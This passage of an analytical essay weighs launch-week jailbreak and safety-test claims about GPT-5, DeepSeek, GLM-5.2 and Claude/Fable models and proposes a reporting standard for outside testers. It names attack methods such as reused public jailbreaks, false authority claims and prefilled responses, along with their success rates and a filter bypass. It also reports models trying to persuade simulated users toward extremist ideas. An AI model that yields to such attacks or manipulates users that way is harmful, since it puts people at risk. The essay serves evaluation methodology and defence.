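GPT-4o beat GPT-5 in SPLX's overall scores by 18 points with no system prompt, 24 with a basic one and 42 with a hardened one. There is reason to distrust gaps of this size, because adding the basic safety prompt lowered GPT-4o's own security score from 82 to 52, while the hardened prompt raised it to 94. The scoring may be unstable, though a safety prompt could conceivably backfire that badly. GPT-4o's lead on security also varied widely, from 80 points with no prompt to 9 with the basic one and 39 with the hardened one.

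Only the 42-point gap is larger than a 30-point allowance for whatever caused that fall. That gap depends on SPLX's own hardening product, which may suit GPT-4o better.

The grader could also have favored GPT-4o throughout. If it counted anything short of a refusal as a failure, it would have marked down GPT-5's safe completions with every system prompt, so the consistent direction of SPLX's results is weaker evidence than it appears.

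CCDH also found more harmful responses from GPT-5 (63) than from GPT-4o (52), but the gap is small. If GPT-5 had really given also 52, a grader that wrongly flagged 11 of GPT-5's 68 harmless responses would have produced the same result. That 16% error rate matches the one Gao found for a widely used classifier, although the grader would also have had to make almost no such mistakes on GPT-4o.

Together, the two tests make it somewhat more likely that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 was the weaker model through the API, but they don't establish it. They also can't be used to rank the two models in ChatGPT.

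### DeepSeek's models

In Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1, all 50 jailbreak attempts succeeded. This result would easily hold up even with a false positive rate of 20%, which is a harsh assumption because people verified the jailbreaks. The comparison with OpenAI's o1 would also hold up, since attacks on o1 succeeded at most about 40% of the time.

Eight months later, the US agency NIST reported a similar result with different requests in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Grading errors alone could explain this gap only if the grader wrongly flagged about 93% of DeepSeek's harmless answers and none of the American models'.

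CAISI wasn't a neutral tester. The administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That might have influenced which results CAISI emphasized, but it is unlikely to explain an 86-point gap. A better objection is that the test left out any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

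FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 largely answers that objection, at least for the newer model, because it used DeepSeek's official API. *Security Stress Test* describes three attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The message and the system prompt |
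| A prefilled response | 99.6% | 150 minutes | The message, the system prompt and the start of the answer |

The second and third attacks need control that app users don't normally have, but the first needs only an ordinary message. Someone had posted that message on social media for use against DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model.

FAR.AI didn't state the number of requests or identify the grader. If 99.6% is a simple share of the requests, there must have been at least 223 of them. Even if the grader had flagged half of all harmless answers, a measured rate of 98% would still mean a true rate of 96%. The model refused every direct request and the grader evidently recognized those refusals, so the high rates didn't come from a grader that flagged almost everything. Empty answers are also an unlikely explanation, because FAR.AI found that the model kept nearly all of its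 ability in biology, chemistry and coding under attack.

Three organizations with different requests and attacks therefore reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek. None of them showed why its models are so weak.

The conclusion also doesn't extend to Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks after the model's release, found it moderately robust against public jailbreaks. CAISI used 30 clearly malicious cyber requests and chose the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model. That choice can only raise the success rate, so it can't explain why GLM-5.2 complied with few of the requests. The best jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

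GLM-5.2 wasn't safe in every respect. It refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, though these weren't worded in an openly malicious way. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A tester who tried only one set of prompts could have reported strong safeguards or none, depending on the set.

CAISI's test shows that a fast evaluation can be careful. To check its setup, the center first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. It also ran the model at the numerical precision that Z.ai appears to use for its customers, and warned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results.

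### The Fable 5 bypass

Whether Amazon's technique opened restricted capabilities depends on what Anthropic had restricted. In its July list, Anthropic classified finding flaws that other models can also find as a low-risk use, and fixing simple flaws as benign. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to fit those two categories.

The code that showed how to exploit one of the flaws is harder to dismiss. According to the July list, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The list exempts finding easy flaws but not writing easy exploits. Read literally, it restricts this code, even though every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same thing. Moussouris would disagree, because she regards the scripts as tests of the repairs. In the passage Willison quoted, she called such work "the most valuable thing an AI model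 can do for defensive security".

Anthropic's own description also changed. On 12 June, it mentioned only the discovery of a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it mentioned the exploit code and called the behavior a borderline case for its safeguards.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that the technique got at least one output the filters were probably meant to stop. No published evidence supports the stronger claim that it gave people the cyber abilities of Mythos 5, although Anthropic's replication could not disprove that claim because its tasks were too easy.

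### 0DIN's count of known jailbreaks

Hall's counts of successes from 0DIN's catalogue (130 for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5) appear to measure how much harder Claude models have become to jailbreak. The most obvious flaw is that the Fable 5 test was interrupted, but this probably can't explain the whole fall. If Fable 5 were no safer than Opus 4.8, 11 successes would mean that 0DIN had tried only about 12% of its catalogue, yet Hall wrote that the company got its run in before access ended. Even if it had finished only a third of the catalogue, the full count would be about 33, still far below 91.

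The fixed list of attacks is a bigger problem. A developer can block known jailbreaks one by one without making the model much better at resisting new ones. Suppose general hardening stops a share $h$ of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8, and fixes aimed at known jailbreaks stop a share $s$ of the rest. If 0DIN ran the same full list on both models, and nothing that had failed on Opus 4.8 worked on Fable 5, then

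$$(1-h)(1-s) = \frac{11}{91} \approx 0.12$$

| Share stopped by specific fixes, $s$ | Share stopped by general hardening, $h$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 88% | 0% |

All four rows fit the counts equally well. An attacker with a new technique would care about $h$, which the counts can't reveal.

AI4I's study of three Claude models offers a rough check on 0DIN's result, because a language model wrote most of AI4I's attacks for the test. On the two attacks that AI4I ran in full on every model, the success rate fell by about half, from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, compared with a fall of 88% in 0DIN's counts. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would expect the smaller fall if a list of known attacks overstates general hardening.

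Hall also doesn't define when a jailbreak "worked". If one harmful answer was enough, the count depends on how many times 0DIN tried each entry. The company could address the larger problem by withholding some new jailbreaks from developers and running them on each model.

### Confirmations, rebuttals and re-tests

Developers sometimes act on outside findings. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models readily tried to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, such as joining extremist groups. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, reported that newer versions made far fewer attempts, and that in some cases the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI says its disclosure led OpenAI and Google to make fixes, but the newsletter also asks for donations, which gives FAR.AI a reason to claim credit, and the newer versions may have changed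 for other reasons.

Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique but disputed its severity, and it rejected Pliny's claim outright. NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI but withheld the prompt when it published, because several models still appeared vulnerable.

A developer's fix is better evidence about a reported failure than a denial, since the developer gains from denying a failure and fixing one takes effort. But a fix confirms only that the failure was real. It can't support a published failure rate, because a developer might well fix something that happens once in a thousand attempts.

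Nobody appears to have counted what share of launch-week claims were re-tested. Of the five in the table above, only the Fable 5 bypass seems to have had a publicly described direct re-test. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek checked Cisco's conclusion with a different test. These five claims are among the most widely reported, so the share for ordinary vendor posts is probably lower.

The closest thing to a count of findings that survive covers academic attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and ran them under the original papers' settings as far as possible. The new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual rates typically differed by 5.7 points in either direction, and the largest differences were 16 points down and 20 points up.

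That is reassuring about honesty, but the study's design somewhat favored a match. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, the agents got a second try, and the researchers kept the new version if it did at least as well. The study also included only papers that used one of two standard request sets, and 22 of the 30 attacks came with official code. Launch-week posts rarely use a standard request set or provide code. Fang and colleagues also followed each paper's definition of success and, where feasible, used the same grader. If the original grader counted harmless answers as harmful, the re-run would probably repeat the mistake, so even a perfect match can't show that the published rate was right.

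## A minimum standard for quick outside tests

Readers often can't judge a launch-week finding because the tester left out simple facts, such as the system prompt or the number of attempts. Researchers, government bodies and AI companies have published guidance on what evaluators should report. Much of it applies to an outsider who attacks a new model's safeguards and publishes two days later, although they didn't write it for that situation.

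### What the existing guidance requires

Chouldechova and colleagues come closest to the subject, with four recommendations on attack success rates. A tester should define what the rate measures, check that the quantities being compared support the claim, check that answering each request would count as a failure, and report how accurate the grader is for each model and attack. The researchers wrote for people who compare systems or attack methods, and they exclude tests that only try to show that a failure can happen, which is what many launch-day tests do. They also give no numbers, so a team with two days can't tell how many requests or human labels would be enough.

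NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft the US standards agency released for comment on 30 January 2026. The draft is for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, including outside evaluators, and covers setting objectives, running the test and reporting the results. NIST thinks automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, as most quick testers are. But the draft focuses on what models can do. According to comments from Princeton University, the draft's introduction says only that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. A test of safeguards also has to account for the attacker's effort, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't involve.

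In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft, which was still the version it cited. The network is made up of government testing bodies, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators. It says they should run each test item several times, check an automated grader against human judgments, report the uncertainty and keep full logs. They should also record the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on. If they adjust their prompts during testing, they should do so on one set of items and report results only from another.

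This is good advice for a quick test, but the network explicitly excludes red teaming, even automated tests of refusals. It also doesn't say what evaluators with few resources should do first, which is the main thing a two-day team needs to know. Finally, it says that using the same grader for every model ensures that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in judging, but this isn't true if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers.

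McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out a more detailed checklist for developers in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A report should state, for example, which safety measures were active, how many times the developer ran the test, and what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Developers can leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. This arrangement would suit jailbreak testers well. However, the criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test with a thorough report could meet all of them. The current version also doesn't cover red teaming.

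In May 2026, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which offers guidance for people who test its models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarizes what evaluators increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Quick testers could disclose all of this. SecureBio, which assesses models' biological risks before release, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and adds practices to keep its work independent and transparent. A tester with an ordinary account has no arrangement with the developer to worry about, but needs clearer rules about evidence.

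Chouldechova's recommendations, the network's guidance and STREAM do not require anyone else to repeat the test before publication. That may be reasonable for a long report with full logs, but a launch-day post often rests on one conversation, so having someone else repeat the test is much more valuable.

### Three levels for three kinds of claim

The standard below combines these proposals with the research on each step of a test. No organization has adopted it. Stronger claims must meet more requirements. A rate needs everything in the first two groups, and a comparison needs all eleven items.

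| Claim | What to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The full transcript with its date and time, redacted if necessary | The same request may never get the same answer again |
| | The exact target system: access route, model name, system prompt, filters and settings | The same model can behave very differently through another route |
| | The number of attempts, including failures and abandoned requests | One success in one try and one in 10,000 are different findings |
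| | The result of one independent re-run | A second person with another account is less likely to make the same mistake about which model answered |
| Rate | The source of the requests, and the rule that answering each one would break | The rate describes only these requests, and some may deserve an answer |
| | Repeated answers to at least some of the requests | They show how often the verdict changes by chance |
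| | A 95% interval that allows for related answers | Five answers to one request are weaker evidence than answers to five requests |
| | The grader's error rates, checked against human labels | A few false alarms can swamp a low failure rate |
| Comparison | Equal effort on every model, including time spent developing the attack | The model that gets more attempts will usually look weaker |
| | The same access route and settings | Otherwise a filter or a system prompt could explain the gap |
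| | The grader's error rates for each model | A grader may misread one model's style more often |

Whoever does the re-run should decide beforehand how many times to try. Twenty independent tries have an 88% chance of reproducing an attack that works one time in ten, but only a 33% chance if it works one time in fifty. The tester should also publish a failed re-run ("0 of 20 for a second person") next to the transcript. The second person should ideally come from another organization, but a colleague who had no part in the test is much better than nobody.

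A tester who calls the answer dangerous, and doesn't just say that a safeguard failed, should also name the expert who checked it.

It helps to write down the intended claim before sending the first request. The International Network considers this kind of preregistration best practice, and half a page is enough for a two-day test. Preregistration stops a team that set out to measure a rate from basing its whole report on one striking answer without disclosing the change.

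### What a two-day test costs

Suppose two people test one model through two access routes, such as the developer's own API and a cloud company's. They choose 100 requests and send each one five times by each route, with the attack, which gives 1,000 answers. A language model grades all of them, and people label 200 by hand. The time might look like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Choosing 100 requests and noting the rule for each, at three minutes per request | 5 |
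| Writing the plan and the grading rubric | 2 |
| Setting up the script and doing a small trial run | 3 |
| Watching the full run | 1 |
| Labelling 200 answers, 40 of them twice, and discussing disagreements | 3.5 |
| Calculating the results | 2 |
| Arranging the independent re-run | 2 |
| Writing the report | 3 |
| **Total** | **21.5** |

Two people working eight-hour days for two days have 32 hours. The labelling time is based on the pace Bin Safi allowed annotators. The other figures are rough estimates, and a team that has never written a testing script should probably double the third one.

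The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to access a system the way its end users do. If those users open an app, one of the two routes should be the app, and someone may have to enter 500 requests by hand. At a minute each, that adds a little over eight hours and brings the total to about 30 hours. That would mean two tedious days, and most teams would do better to enter a smaller sample.

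The API bill is small. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the 1,000 answers cost $40 if each request takes 500 tokens, including its attack text, and each answer takes 1,500. A grader at the same prices, reading 2,500 tokens and writing 200 for each answer, adds about $18. A baseline that sends every request once by each route without the attack brings the total to about $70. A model that reasons at length might use ten times as many output tokens, but the whole test would still cost less than $500.

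How precise is the result? Take one route, with 500 answers, of which the grader flags 75, or 15%. The team labels 100 answers from this route, half of them flagged. People judge 33 of the 50 flagged answers harmful and none of the 50 unflagged ones. The corrected failure rate is

$$0.15 \times \frac{33}{50} + 0.85 \times \frac{0}{50} = 9.9\%$$

If the correlation between answers to the same request is again 0.6, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 16%. Reading only 50 of the 75 flagged answers barely widens it. The unflagged answers add more uncertainty, because finding no failures in 50 of them is still consistent with failures in up to 6% of all unflagged answers, which could add five percentage points to the failure rate. If the team also finds none among the 50 unflagged answers from the other route, and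 the grader makes the same mistakes on both routes, unflagged failures could add only about two and a half points.

So the team can tell a 10% failure rate from 1% or 30%, but not from 15%. That is enough for most purposes in launch week. Sending 500 different requests once each would narrow the interval to between 8% and 13%, but choosing 400 more requests at the same pace would take another 20 hours.

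Using the same requests on both routes lets the test detect smaller differences between them. Suppose both failure rates are near 10%, and a request that often succeeds on one route usually does so on the other (a correlation of 0.8). The test then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points, if grading errors are the same on both routes. With separate requests for each route, the difference would have to be about ten points for the same chance of detection.

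A second model would cost another $70 and take perhaps six more hours, mostly for labelling, since the team has already chosen the requests and written the script. Two people could therefore compare two models through APIs in two days, with little time to spare if something went wrong.

### Scoring two published reports

NeuralTrust's single success against GPT-5 and AI4I's large study of three Claude models are at opposite ends of the range.

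| Item | Jordà, for NeuralTrust | AI4I study |
|---|---|---|
| Dated transcript | Partly: a short, redacted excerpt in a dated post | Partly: the opening words of a few answers, without dates |
| Exact target system | Partly: names gpt-5-chat, but not the route, system prompt or settings | Partly: names the models and an API gateway, but is unclear about safeguards |
| Number of attempts | No | Yes |
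| Independent re-run | No | No |
| Source of requests | Not needed | Partly: lists categories, but not the requests or who wrote them |
| Repeated answers | Not needed | No: each main attack ran once per request |
| Interval | Not needed | No, but readers can calculate one |
| Checked grader | Not needed | Partly: a five-model panel, with few human checks |
| Equal effort | Not needed | Partly: a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 |
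| Same route | Not needed | Yes |
| Grader errors per model | Not needed | No |

NeuralTrust's post does not fully meet any of the four items for an existence claim, although Jordà's wording in the results table is suitably modest. Reporting the number of attempts and the settings, and having a colleague try the same thing, would have fixed most of this with an hour or two of extra work. Jordà also writes that the approach "increased the likelihood" of the model moving toward a harmful answer. Supporting that claim would take far more work, because it compares two ways of asking and the rate for each must be measured.

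The AI4I study easily supports the claim that all three models can fail. Its rates and rankings are less certain, though the missing confidence intervals are the smallest problem. With 15,652 attempts per model on the two shared attacks, chance would move each rate by at most about 0.6 percentage points either way, even if both attacks always got the same result on the same request. Changing the number of panel votes needed moves the rates by several points. A day of human labelling would have improved the study far more than any statistical refinement.

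One of the ten request categories includes medical, legal and financial advice, along with market manipulation and psychological manipulation. It produced almost a quarter of the confirmed jailbreaks against each of the two Fable models on the shared attacks. The panel had to judge the answers harmful, so these requests can't all be ordinary questions about health or tax. But without the list of requests or a success rate for the unaltered ones, readers can't tell how many deserved an answer.

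The study is also inconsistent about what it tested. Its limitations section says that it didn't model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of real products, but its conclusion says that the models faced the attacks "in hardened configurations". Since Fable 5 left so many attempts unanswered, it matters a good deal whether a filter, the model or a technical fault was responsible.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 mainly lacks human labels for each model. The finding that Fable 5.1 was a step backwards also lacks these labels, and the newer attacker model weakens it further.

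### A short version for journalists and editors

A reporter on deadline can't check eleven items, but can put six questions to the tester:

1. What exactly did you test, and how did you reach it? If the answer is "the API with no system prompt", the story shouldn't say "ChatGPT".
2. How many times did you try, and on how many requests and models? Without a number, "at least once" is accurate and "easily" is not.
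3. Has anybody else made it work? Another outlet's story about the same post doesn't count.
4. Who decided that the answers were harmful, and did a qualified person read them?
5. Did the other models get the same test? If not, leave out "safer", "weaker" and "worse than".
6. What do you sell, and have you told the developer?

An accurate sentence about NeuralTrust's finding would have been: "NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says it got a version of GPT-5 to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail; it published part of the conversation but not the number of attempts." The published stories were more dramatic. The headline needs the same check, because people who read only the headline won't see a qualification in the fourth paragraph.

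Editors should also be careful with databases that seem to confirm a story. The AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor's entry on the NeuralTrust test states that the technique can bypass GPT-5's safety systems. The monitor carries a warning that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views. Such an entry shows that the story circulated, but it isn't a second test of the technique.

### Small testers, developers and deadlines

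An unpaid hobbyist may not have 21 hours for a test, and a standard that only well-funded groups can meet would leave testing to vendors and developers. The existence level avoids most of this problem. Counting attempts takes almost no effort, and 20 more tries by a friend might take half an hour. A tester who can't find anyone to do the re-run can still publish and note that nobody has repeated the test yet.

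Developers could abuse this list, however, by dismissing a real failure because the tester forgot to record the temperature. A missing item should therefore weaken the claim without cancelling the finding. If a comparison doesn't report grader errors separately for each side, it should be read as two uncertain rates. A rate from an unchecked grader shows only that at least one harmful answer exists, provided somebody has read one in full.

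*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests a looser alternative. It says evaluators should aim to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The aim is reasonable, but it helps experienced evaluators more than newcomers, who don't yet know what "enough" includes. A short list is easier to follow and makes omissions easier to spot.

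Testers can fairly point out that developers don't meet such standards either. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For seven of the 23 criteria they counted, no report earned even partial credit. None included an example question, full details of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or a description of what result would have overturned its conclusions. Google's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one benchmark, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23. Low scores were likely, because all three assessors had helped write STREAM and the developers had published before it existed. The companies had a chance to dispute the scores.

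One of the omissions could easily have misled readers about risk by making o3 look no better at virology than the older o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested them on the harder version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The report named the easier format but didn't explain how it might affect the result.

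This is a good argument for applying the same list to developers, but a poor excuse for outside testers. Their work is valuable mainly because readers can't simply take the developer's word. If an outside test is just as hard to check, readers have to take that on trust too.

Testers should report some findings before they have measured them precisely. If a chatbot encourages suicidal users, the tester should contact the developer within the hour and warn the public as soon as there is an authentic transcript. An early warning with one good transcript is more useful than a careful percentage a week later. The levels let a team publish the existence claim on the first day, the rate on the third, and the comparison once it has tested the other model. Waiting those few days does little harm to a buyer choosing between two models, while a wrong ranking may circulate for months.

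A team in a hurry can postpone the grading, the interval and the second model, but it has to save every request and answer from the first attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct mistakes afterwards without very detailed logs.
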